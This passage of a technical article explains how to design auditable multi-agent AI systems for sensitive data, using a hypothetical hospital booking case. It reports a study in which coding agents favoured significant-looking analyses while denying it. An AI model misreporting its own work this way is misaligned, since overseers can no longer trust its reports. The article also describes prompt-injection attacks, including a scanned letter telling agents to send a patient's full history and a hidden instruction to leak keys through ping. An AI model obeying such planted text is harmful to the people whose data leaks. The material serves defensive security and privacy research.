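# Designing multi-agent AI systems that handle sensitive data so that their actions can be audited and overseen

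## What is being designed, and where the ideas come from

A multi-agent AI system consists of several programs, each built around a language model, that divide a task and exchange messages to complete it. Organisations use such systems on patient files, financial records and legal documents. This data is sensitive because its disclosure or misuse can harm someone, or because a law or contract restricts it. The programs read the data, and they also send emails, make payments and change records. Designing such a system for audit and oversight means building it so that people can authorise its important actions, inspect and stop them, and later work out what happened. Many of the design principles come from computer security research in the 1970s and work on log files in the 1990s. Some of these principles fit language models badly, and researchers are now reworking them.

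### A hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a booking clerk at a hospital asks a coordinator agent to arrange a follow-up visit for a patient recovering from knee surgery. The coordinator splits the job among three other agents. A records agent opens the patient's file to find out when the surgeon wants to see her and what kind of appointment she needs. An insurance agent asks the insurer to confirm that her policy covers the visit. A messaging agent texts her the date. The whole job takes a few minutes.

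The next day the patient phones her insurer about something else, and the employee mentions her depression. A psychiatrist entered that diagnosis in her hospital file four years ago, and it has nothing to do with her knee. The insurer needed her policy number, the type of visit and the date to confirm cover.

The hospital now has to find out what happened, whether its rules allowed it, on whose authority the agents acted, and whether anyone could have stopped it. There are several possible explanations. The records agent may have summarised the whole file when the coordinator needed only two facts from it, and the coordinator may have pasted that summary into its instructions to the insurance agent. The insurance agent may have found the diagnosis in notes that all the agents share. A letter scanned into the file may have contained a sentence asking for the full history to go to the insurer,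 and an agent may have treated it as an instruction. The clerk may have approved a request without opening the attachment. Or the agents may have had no part in it, and the insurer may have learned of the depression years ago from a pharmacy bill. Each explanation would require a different fix, except the last, which would require none.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar case, in which a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email that turns out to disclose too much. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible, and they argue that for most deployed systems these questions cannot be answered with confidence. The hospital's remaining question, whether anyone could have stopped the disclosure, concerns oversight.

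### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that its text can trigger actions. *SkVM* (2026), a paper about running the same agent instructions on different models and software, describes a loop in which the agent receives a task, reasons about what to do, issues a tool call, observes the result and reasons again until the task is done. A tool call is a structured request to read a file, run a command or contact another service. The records agent's first call might name a tool for opening patient files and give the patient's number.

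The model writes that request, and the harness carries it out. The harness is the software between the model and everything else. It maintains the connection to the model, lists the tools the agent may call, executes the calls, and controls how much of the conversation goes into the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. The harness usually also writes the log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which covers the company's service for hosting agents, describes a design that stores the log outside the harness so that the log survives a crash, but the harness still writes the events into it. The same program therefore performs the actions and writes the account of them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far an outsider can check such an account.

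Agents also have memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between the context window, a scratchpad for work in progress, and long-term storage in a database. It makes the harness responsible for all three, and for routing messages between agents. When several agents read and write the same store, they have shared memory, and information can pass between them without a message. For example, the records agent can leave a note on Monday that the insurance agent reads on Tuesday while working on something else.

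A consequential action is one with effects outside the agent, such as sending a message, paying, deleting, or reading a restricted file. Reading counts because a diagnosis in an agent's context can turn up in anything the agent writes afterwards. Nian and colleagues similarly hold that an audit needs the tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents, but not every internal state of the model.

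### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the aim, and it is met when an auditor can tell whether the system kept to its policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. At the hospital, auditing begins when the patient complains, months after engineers settled the system's auditability by choosing what to record.

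The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, given how the paper defines its terms, so the substantive part is the five conditions it sets for the evidence. The paper's definition of accountability is also narrower than the everyday one. A court might hold the hospital liable without any log, simply because the patient's data was in its care. But without evidence, the hospital could not show which component failed, or that none did.

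An audit cannot simply rely on agents' descriptions of their own conduct, because those descriptions are also text the model generated. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) had agents run statistical analyses, then reran them on altered data to see how the agents chose their results. Some agents strongly favoured analyses that looked statistically significant while stating that they did not.

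Operators monitor a system to notice trouble while it runs, and a dashboard that displays prompts and tool names may be enough for that. But if it leaves out who approved an action, which agent asked for it and what kind of data it involved, an auditor may still be unable to reach a verdict. Oversight is people's ability to understand, approve, stop or correct what agents do. A system can have auditability or oversight without the other. The hospital might hold a flawless record of a disclosure that nobody had any chance to prevent, or the clerk might approve every outgoing request while the software keeps no record of what she saw.

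European law also treats auditing and oversight separately. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Both requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in its Annex I.

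Claims about oversight need audit evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no permission covering that message. The click shows that the interface registered a confirmation under somebody's account, which the firm's own policy does not count as authorisation.

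### Older ideas from computer security

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing systems that several people share. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Least privilege is best known for limiting the damage from an accident or error, but Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it also helps with auditing, because there are fewer programs to examine when someone asks how a privilege was misused. If only the records agent can open patient files, the hospital's inquiry into who read the diagnosis starts with one agent instead of four.

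Another principle is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For example, if an insurance agent's access to a patient's details ended with the booking, a stored approval should not give the agent those details a week later.

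A design for the component that does the checking already existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account. It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, fell short because it suspended its memory checks whenever it acted on a user's behalf and, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to verify.

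A language model is much further from meeting the size requirement, which is a good reason to do the checking outside the model. In an agent system, the reference monitor becomes an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every action must pass through. It allows each action, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.

Access checks do not cover everything that went wrong at the hospital. The records agent was entitled to open the file and the insurance agent was entitled to write to the insurer, so the diagnosis could have left the hospital even if every check had passed. Saltzer and Schroeder treated controlling what recipients do with information as a separate and harder problem, which they called "putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who wants to stop a tax adviser from passing income figures to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Systems that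 attempted such control were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

Saltzer and Schroeder were also lukewarm about a suggestion of the time to record breaches reliably instead of building more elaborate mechanisms to prevent them. They replied that a clever attacker who has broken into a computer can also erase the traces. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, partly answered that objection with a cryptographic method for keeping logs on a machine that an attacker may later capture. The attacker cannot read entries from before the capture, and cannot change or destroy them without detection. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey state that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one, and that attackers who control the machine can make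 it log whatever they want. Similarly, if a harness never records some messages, its log can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it.

### What language models change

With ordinary software, a developer fixes the steps in advance, and a reviewer can read the code to see which permissions it needs. An agent works out its steps as it goes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, that the job is done. The agent should have permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can draw up that list until the request arrives. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the list has to change, and by then the agent may have read text from strangers. Clearing the agent's context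 before setting new permissions is the secure option, but it also erases what the agent has learned.

Text from strangers is a security risk because a model receives instructions and data in the same form. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file to read secret keys and pass them to `ping`, a command that tests network connections. The harness required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but allowed `ping` without it. The address lookup that `ping` triggers carried the keys to the attacker.

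To be useful, agents must follow some of the instructions they find in text. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is also text from outside. In the patient's file, the records agent should act on the surgeon's note "see again in six weeks" but not on a request in a scanned letter to send the patient's full history to the insurer.

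*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and puts the security rules outside it. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model that try to separate instructions from data. This conjecture extrapolates from a long run of broken defences, and better training may weaken it. The case for outside enforcement doesn't depend on it, because a check on outgoing requests works the same way whether an attacker, an ordinary error or a misaligned objective produced the request. But the check enforces only the written policy, and the paper leaves open whether that policy captures what the hospital and its patients want.

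Agents also exchange free text, which can include anything, whereas a conventional booking program would send the insurer a form with three fields and no place for a psychiatric diagnosis. An ordinary program can attach a label such as "psychiatric" to a piece of data and track it from step to step, but a model blends everything in its context when it writes, so it is hard to tell which inputs a given sentence came from. Handoffs also obscure responsibility. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not the other agent that delegated the task.

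### How the parts fit together

A design that addresses these difficulties has five parts. Data-flow rules determine which information may reach each agent and each outside party. Permissions determine what each agent may do and trace its authority to a person. The audit record preserves what the agents did. In human review, a person checks selected actions, and investigation reconstructs events after something goes wrong.

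The enforcement point combines the first four. When the insurance agent tries to send its request, this component can check the agent's permission, compare the contents with the data-flow rules, hold the request for the clerk if the rules require it, and write an entry whatever the outcome. Nian and colleagues make a related point about timing. Before deployment, engineers can scan the code and find that the tool for writing to insurers lacks an approval step, but they cannot know what the agents will do. While the system runs, the enforcement point can both block an action and create evidence of it. Afterwards, investigators have only the evidence that survives and cannot recover details that nobody captured.

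So a weakness in one part tends to cause problems in another. If all four agents log in under the same account, even a detailed record won't show which one took an action. If the data-flow rules don't single out requests that contain medical details, the clerk has to review everything or nothing, and if her screen shows only "coverage request, approve?", an investigator can learn very little from her approval. The record will often have to contain the outgoing message, including the diagnosis, to prove that the diagnosis went to the insurer, so the hospital needs data-flow rules and permissions for the record as well.

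## How private data spreads between agents, and rules that limit it

The hospital's messaging agent texted the patient only a date, so a check of that text would have found no problem, but the diagnosis leaked by another route. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, lists seven such routes, called channels.

The final output goes to the user. Agents send each other messages when they hand over work or report back. Tool inputs are the values an agent puts into a call, such as the text of a request to an insurer, and tool results are what the call returns, such as a patient's whole file. Agents can also leave notes in shared memory. Logs copy much of this traffic and can also leak it. Stored files, such as a letter that an agent saved as a PDF, remain after the job ends.

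El Yagoubi and colleagues class messages and shared memory as internal channels and the other five as external. Commercial privacy filters sit at the external boundary. None of the four frameworks for building agents that the study covered (LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT and MetaGPT) had comparable controls on internal traffic.

### How often agents leak

Each of AgentLeak's 1,000 scenarios has a set of private fields, and the ones the task needs are marked as allowed. A leak occurs when a private field that isn't allowed appears in a channel. Two professionals, such as healthcare compliance officers, rated every field, and a field was allowed only if both thought the task definitely or probably required it. The median scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task needs 3.

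Under this strict definition, the records agent leaks as soon as it mentions depression to the coordinator, even though both belong to the hospital and nobody outside has learned anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that internal spread matters because attackers who break into one agent, or companies that host the memory store, may be able to read what the other agents passed along. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR limit how widely an organisation can share data internally.

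The scenarios are split equally among healthcare, finance, law and general corporate work. The team ran each one on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, and kept 4,979 of the 5,000 paired runs. Software searched the channels for planted markers and for known formats such as social security numbers, and a language model judged whether a passage revealed a field in different words. A human expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed with 94. In a breakdown of 226 leaks, 82% were rephrasings, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code, which a filter that looks for number patterns would miss.

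With two agents, private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7%, and into messages between agents in 68.8%. It leaked into at least one of these places in 68.9% of runs. When a single agent did the same jobs, private data leaked into its final output in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work therefore made leaks in the final output less common, but private data spread in more runs overall.

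In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs (41.7%), an internal channel leaked private data while the final output was clean. The paper describes this as the share of violations that a check of final outputs alone would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Of the runs that leaked at all, such a check would miss about 60%.

Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked private data. Half the scenarios contained no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. The agents passed on more than the task required. The exact rate is less certain, because messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs in a smaller test of the four frameworks, also without attacks. The paper attributes this difference to attacks, but its own breakdown shows about as much leakage without them, so the choice of scenarios probably matters a lot.

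The leak rate also varied by model. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models tested date from 2024, and no run had more than two agents.

AgentLeak also tests defences. In one set of scenarios without attacks, a filter on final outputs cut their leak rate from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. Telling the agents to protect privacy cut the output rate to 19% and the internal rate only to 29%. In a separate trial of 120 scenarios, a program between the agents masked disallowed fields in messages and memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where agents had a legitimate need to share data. This is good evidence for enforcing privacy rules on internal traffic as well as final outputs, though it comes from a small prototype.

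Newer models still leak private data. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 office tasks involving email, documents, calendars and similar applications. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent will not leak. In one case, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background-check record.

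These tasks were stress tests. Their instructions never asked for private data but invited extra detail, for instance by requesting a briefing that a reader could understand on its own. Ordinary requests might produce fewer leaks. The study also tested only single agents, so unlike AgentLeak, it did not measure leaks in messages between agents. The agents leaked credit-card details in 17.1% of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7%. A diagnosis in a sentence of clinical notes looks more like a personal preference than like credit-card details.

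The number of disclosures found also depends on how researchers count them. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which covers nine models from 2026, counts disclosures from the values each tool received, not from what the model claims to have sent. A hospital could test its own system the same way by connecting its agents to mock versions of the insurer's service and the text-message service.

### Data minimisation and contextual integrity

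AgentLeak tests for data minimisation, which means that each recipient should get only the data its task requires. Under contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of its setting. As *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains, the theory judges a disclosure by its setting, by who is telling whom, and by what people in those roles normally expect. For example, a patient expects her psychiatrist to tell her surgeon about a drug that affects anaesthesia, but she does not expect the booking desk to tell an insurer about her depression while confirming a knee appointment.

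The two tests often agree, but not always. If the records agent tells the coordinator the surgeon's middle name, it breaks data minimisation but no norm that people care about. The reverse case is more serious. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to complete an employer's absence form that requires a diagnosis. A rule based only on what the task needs would allow the disclosure, even though medical confidentiality forbids it. The hospital therefore has to check whether the task is legitimate before deciding which fields it needs.

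El Yagoubi and colleagues cite contextual integrity as their foundation, but their raters judged whether disclosures were necessary. Guo and colleagues built cases in which the disclosure was both inappropriate and unnecessary. A language model judged each disclosure from three standpoints, ranging from very protective of privacy to relaxed, and they kept a case only if the model judged the disclosure inappropriate from all three. They also compared the disclosure with the text of a privacy policy or law, and confirmed that the agent could finish the task without the protected data.

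*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) applied contextual integrity to conversations between two agents. Each agent held the memories of an invented person, averaging 147 facts about subjects such as health, money and housing. One agent contacted the other for a purpose, such as negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 labelled each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share for that purpose. Ten people and 49 purposes gave 4,410 pairings.

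Agents that disclosed more of the facts a task required also disclosed more of the facts they should have withheld. Qwen3-4B-Instruct disclosed about 40% of the necessary facts and 3.6% of the inappropriate ones, while Llama-3.1-8B disclosed about 26% and 0.9%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that leakage rises with capability. But they measure capability by the share of necessary facts disclosed, and a model that discloses more information overall will score well on that without being more capable. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in fact leaked less than the 4-billion-parameter ones.

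One prompt told the agents that finishing the task was of the utmost importance and that they must share everything necessary, but nothing unnecessary or private. Leakage was 39% higher with this prompt than without it, despite its ban on sharing private data. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, whose instructions also pushed agents towards completeness.

When conversations grew from one turn to six, leakage rose from 1.6% to 4.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking but stayed flat for Qwen3-8B-Thinking. All seven models tested were open-weight, had 4 to 70 billion parameters, and were much less capable than the current leading models. The agents also had no tools or shared store, so the study is little help in predicting the rates a hospital should expect.

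### Secrets that come from combining answers

Messages that are harmless individually can reveal private information when combined, which Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) call compositional leakage in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In their main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second can match customer numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone learns from the first agent that a certain customer is named John, from the second that he bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and from the third that he has no diagnosed heart condition. The questioner can infer that John is worried about his heart and is checking it himself, although no agent held or disclosed that information.

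Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one that a legitimate user might want. An attacking agent running Qwen3-32B questioned the defending agents one at a time. For each defence, the table gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely and the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

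| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and the agent's own query history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner already knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Shared query histories, with a veto for every agent | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

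For the two weaker models, reasoning about the questioner's aims blocked most attacks but also many legitimate requests. Pooling the histories blocked nearly as many attacks and kept more of the useful answers. GPT-5 did well with only the list and its own history, so a stronger model may need a simpler defense. The attack rates are an upper bound, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of whom to ask and what to ask, which a real attacker would have to work out.

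Limits on individual agents don't add up to a limit on the system either. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain in which each agent passes its output to the next. They measure leakage as mutual information, meaning how much an output reduces an observer's uncertainty about a secret. Let agent i in a chain of N agents reveal at most εᵢ about its own secret. Under their assumptions, the final output then reveals at most

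ε₁·2ᴺ⁻¹ + ε₂·2ᴺ⁻² + … + εₙ (where n = N)

about all the secrets together. With four agents and the same limit ε for each, the total is 15ε, of which the first agent accounts for 8ε. The formula is a ceiling, and real chains may fall far below it, but it gives a reason to be strictest at the start. At the hospital, that means limiting what the records agent extracts from the file, before three other agents have had a chance to reuse it.

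### How information-flow control works

Access control determines whether an agent may open a file, while information-flow control restricts what happens to the contents afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder called this second problem "putting strings on information." The system attaches a label to each piece of data, combines the labels when it combines the data, and checks the resulting label before any data leaves the system.

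*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind that Microsoft researchers built for AI agents. One kind of label lists the people or organisations that may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only readers on both lists may read the result. For example, the hospital might label the policy number {booking staff, clinicians, insurer, patient} and the depression diagnosis {clinicians, patient}. A text that draws on both gets the label {clinicians, patient}. FIDES blocks any tool call that would send data to a recipient who is not on the data's list.

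A second kind of label records whether data is trusted. Any mixture that includes untrusted data is untrusted, and a typical rule forbids consequential actions that an agent chose after reading untrusted text. This defends against the scanned letter with a hidden instruction.

FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can be certain which parts shaped the output. If the whole patient file enters the context, the agent can no longer send the insurer anything, even the policy number. To avoid this, FIDES keeps restricted data out of the context.

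1. The clerk's request starts the job with the label {booking staff, clinicians, insurer, patient}.
2. The tool for opening patient files returns the file with a label on each field. The policy number has the same label as the request, so it goes into the agent's context.
3. The diagnosis has a shorter list of readers. FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. It does the same with the surgeon's notes, which mention the patient's antidepressants.
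4. The agent still needs to know the type of visit, which is in those notes. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to read them and pick one value from a fixed list, such as "surgical follow-up" or "physiotherapy".
5. The answer inherits the notes' restrictions, but its label also records that it is one choice from a short list. The hospital's policy allows a value of that kind to go to the insurer, because it can carry very little information.
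6. The agent writes to the insurer with the policy number, the type of visit and the date. The insurer may read all three, and FIDES sends the request.
7. Had the agent attached the variable with the diagnosis, FIDES would have filled in the contents together with their label, found that the insurer was not on the list, and blocked the call.

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES around a single agent's loop. With four agents, every message and every note in shared memory must carry its labels, because data is no longer protected if its label is lost when one agent hands it to another. *SafeFlow* (2026) extends labels across a whole multi-agent workflow in this way.

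Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 prompt injections. Without label checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With the checks on, none succeeded, whether or not the agent also used variables. The checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks. FIDES, which also uses variables, completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of messaging tasks with the same checks.

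Part of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a later OpenAI model, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better still. A bigger gap for the hospital is that the tests moved data into variables only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. They also left out the fixed-list answers of step 4. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the defence against the scanned letter than for the protection of the diagnosis.

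Reader lists also don't specify why someone may see data. The insurer may well need the diagnosis to pay the psychiatrist's bill, but a list that includes the insurer for that purpose would also let an agent send the diagnosis with the knee appointment. To prevent this, the hospital would need a separate label for each purpose. FIDES also does not stop indirect flows, in which an agent's choice of action reveals information. If the agents consult a service for psychiatric drug interactions only for certain patients, anyone who can see those calls learns something about the patients without reading their files.

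Combinations of data are harder to control. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control as the one mechanism in their survey that covers both compositional leakage and inferences across sessions. Reader lists alone are not enough. A questioner who may read John's name, purchases and claims separately is on all three reader lists, and therefore also on the list for the combined data. To block the combination, the system would need an extra rule about it and a history of what each questioner has already received. Costa and colleagues note that their check could take past actions into account, but someone would still have to foresee which combinations are dangerous.

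### Why labels spread, and what it costs to stop them

Combining two reader lists can remove readers but never add them, so labels become stricter over time. Once one restricted field is in an agent's context, everything the agent writes inherits the restriction, even a message like "your appointment is on Tuesday". The coordinator that receives this message becomes restricted too, and so does every agent it writes to. If the agents keep their memory, the next patient's booking starts out restricted. Security researchers call this label creep.

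Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much the arrangement of agents affects the spread of restrictive labels. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, without a language model, and counted the calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one, since a policy might block those. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing all messages through a central hub raised the share of these calls by about 5 percentage points over the best possible layout, and a ring raised it by about 3. Linking every agent directly to every other matched the best layout, because no agent picked up labels from messages it was only forwarding.

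The hospital's coordinator is a hub of this kind. The hospital could let the records agent write directly to the insurance agent, but it would then have more connections to monitor. Twenty agents that all link to each other have 190 connections, compared with 20 if each links only to a hub. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also slowed the spread, which is another reason to let only the records agent open files. Yet even the best layout left many calls restricted. The simulation is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every restricted call as lost usefulness, when a policy might allow many of them. Still, the results show that layout alone is not enough, and that a system also needs more precise tracking or a way to remove labels.

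One way to label an answer more precisely is to work out which inputs influenced it, generate it again from those inputs alone, and apply only their labels. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work like this and report that the answers are about as useful as before. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that reads an agent's log after the run is over and looks for links between a source, such as a web page or a stored note, and a later action. It searches for planted codes, shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have done the same thing if the source had contained neutral text. It also keeps the source's label with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can connect a forecast stored on one day with a report written three days later.

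On 400 test cases, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, because in this comparison it treated almost any path from a source to an action as a flow. The comparison favors NeuroTaint, because Cai and colleagues, who built it, wrote the test cases around the kinds of flow it looks for, while FIDES is designed to block actions. Still, about half the cases FIDES flagged involved no real flow, which illustrates label creep.

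NeuroTaint's analysis takes only about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, but its main drawback is that it comes too late to block anything. It could help the hospital find which note the diagnosis came from, but by then the insurer would already have the diagnosis. In ten of its 13 misses, repeated rewording or storage in memory had obscured the original, and the same could happen to a diagnosis that passes through three agents' summaries.

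*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) prevents the spread by keeping tool results away from the planning model, so their labels cannot build up in its context. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software then checks the labels at every step, including steps that depend on an earlier result. This covers some of the indirect flows that FIDES leaves open. If the plan passes, a simple program carries it out exactly as written. SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". If someone asks on Tuesday to pay Monday's invoice, the restrictions on Monday's data still apply.

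SPA let through 0.0% of attacks on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But switching on the label checks reduced the share of tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the first benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the second. Girrens and Wang trace most of the loss to the trust labels, since much ordinary work requires acting on outside information, such as paying an invoice using an account number that a stranger supplied. SPA also never revises a plan. If the insurer replied with a question the plan didn't cover, the hospital's agents would have to stop, and the clerk would have to make a new request.

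The remaining option is to remove labels deliberately, which is known in computer security as declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends it for selected releases of sensitive data, along with a counterpart for trust, called endorsement, which lets an agent rely on chosen outside data for a stated purpose. Systems differ in who or what may decide. In *GIF* (2026), software estimates how much information flowed from each labelled fragment of text into the output, and a language model then allows or denies the action. *SafeFlow* lets a model point to relevant evidence but not authorise a release by itself. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), fixed code applies the release rule and consults a separate checker before sensitive records go to an unknown recipient. The checker answers only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could reveal something about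 the records.

If the hospital can write down a rule for releasing data, fixed code is a safer way to apply it than a model, because the model would have to read text that an attacker may have written. For example, a rule could release the type of visit from a restricted note whenever it matches one of ten listed values. A free-text answer to an unexpected question from the insurer would not fit such a rule, so the enforcement point should hold it for a person to review.

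## Identity, permissions and delegation between agents

Besides controlling where information goes, a hospital has to control which agent may act, for whom, and for how long. If the agent handling insurance writes to the insurer, the hospital should be able to verify that this agent sent the request, that a booking clerk started the job, and that the clerk was authorized to start it.

### Why a shared account fails

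A service account is a login for a program instead of a person. The quickest way to connect four agents to the hospital's systems is to have them share one service account, which then needs every permission that any of the agents needs. The records agent has to open patient files, so the messaging agent can open them too, although its job is only to text patients. Anyone who takes over the messaging agent with a prompt injection gains the same access.

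A shared account also makes the logs much less useful. The patient database records only that the account opened a file at 10:42, not which agent opened it or who asked. An investigator could look up the time in the harness's log, but the database entry would no longer be independent evidence of which agent acted. If one agent misbehaves, the hospital can only cut it off by disabling the account, which also stops the other three.

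Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, used a simulation with 8,100 combinations of tool and resource to compare the possible damage under shared and task-specific credentials. An attacker who took over an agent with a shared credential could use all 8,100 combinations. When the credential covered only the agent's task, the attacker could use an average of 1.5 over 2,000 random scenarios. The gap was bound to be large because the simulation assumed that the shared credential opened everything. The more useful lesson is that each new system the hospital connects to a shared account gives every hijacked agent more to attack, while a credential for one task covers no more than before.

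### Separate identities and narrower grants

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a small program, an authorisation broker, that replaces the shared credential with a chain of separate permissions. At the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The hospital gives each agent its own identity and a cryptographic key to prove it. Software replaces the keys regularly.
2. The clerk logs in and asks for the booking. The broker gives the coordinator a token, a signed statement of what its holder may do, which names the clerk as the source of the authority.
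3. The coordinator hands part of the job to the records agent and asks the broker for a second token. This one works only for the records agent, covers only that part of the job, and expires within minutes. The broker refuses to include any permission that the coordinator's own token lacks. The rule that a handoff may narrow authority but never widen it is called attenuation.
4. The records agent tries to open the file. An enforcement point outside the model checks the token's signature, its expiry time, the identity of the sender and the limits on the task. Nothing the model writes can change the result.
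5. The enforcement point logs the action together with the delegation chain, which runs from the clerk through the coordinator to the records agent.
6. If something goes wrong, an administrator revokes a token, and every token derived from it stops working.

Commercial products already support the first step. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, distinguishes between a blueprint (the template for an agent), an agent identity (one running instance) and a user account that lets an agent act as a user. The audit log marks each type and links every instance to its blueprint. A hospital that runs twenty copies of its records agent could therefore find out which copy opened a file and, if the blueprint was faulty, which other copies to check.

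Giving each agent its own identity doesn't by itself connect an action to a person. An agent in Entra can sign in with permissions delegated by a user or with its own. When it uses its own, the log can identify the agent, but the sign-in doesn't rely on any user's authority. The hospital would need the chain of tokens to show that the clerk started the job.

### Working out what an agent may do

An agent at the end of a chain may do only what every grant in the chain allows. If G₀ is the set of things the clerk may do, and G₁ to Gₖ are the later grants and limits, the agent's effective authority E is their intersection:

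E = G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₖ

The table applies this to the records agent.

| Grant or limit | Patients | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's job | Everyone at the orthopaedic clinic | See policy numbers, phone numbers and visit types; request cover; book visits; text patients | End of shift |
| Clerk to coordinator | This patient | The same | After 30 minutes |
| Coordinator to records agent | This patient | See the policy number and visit type | After 5 minutes |
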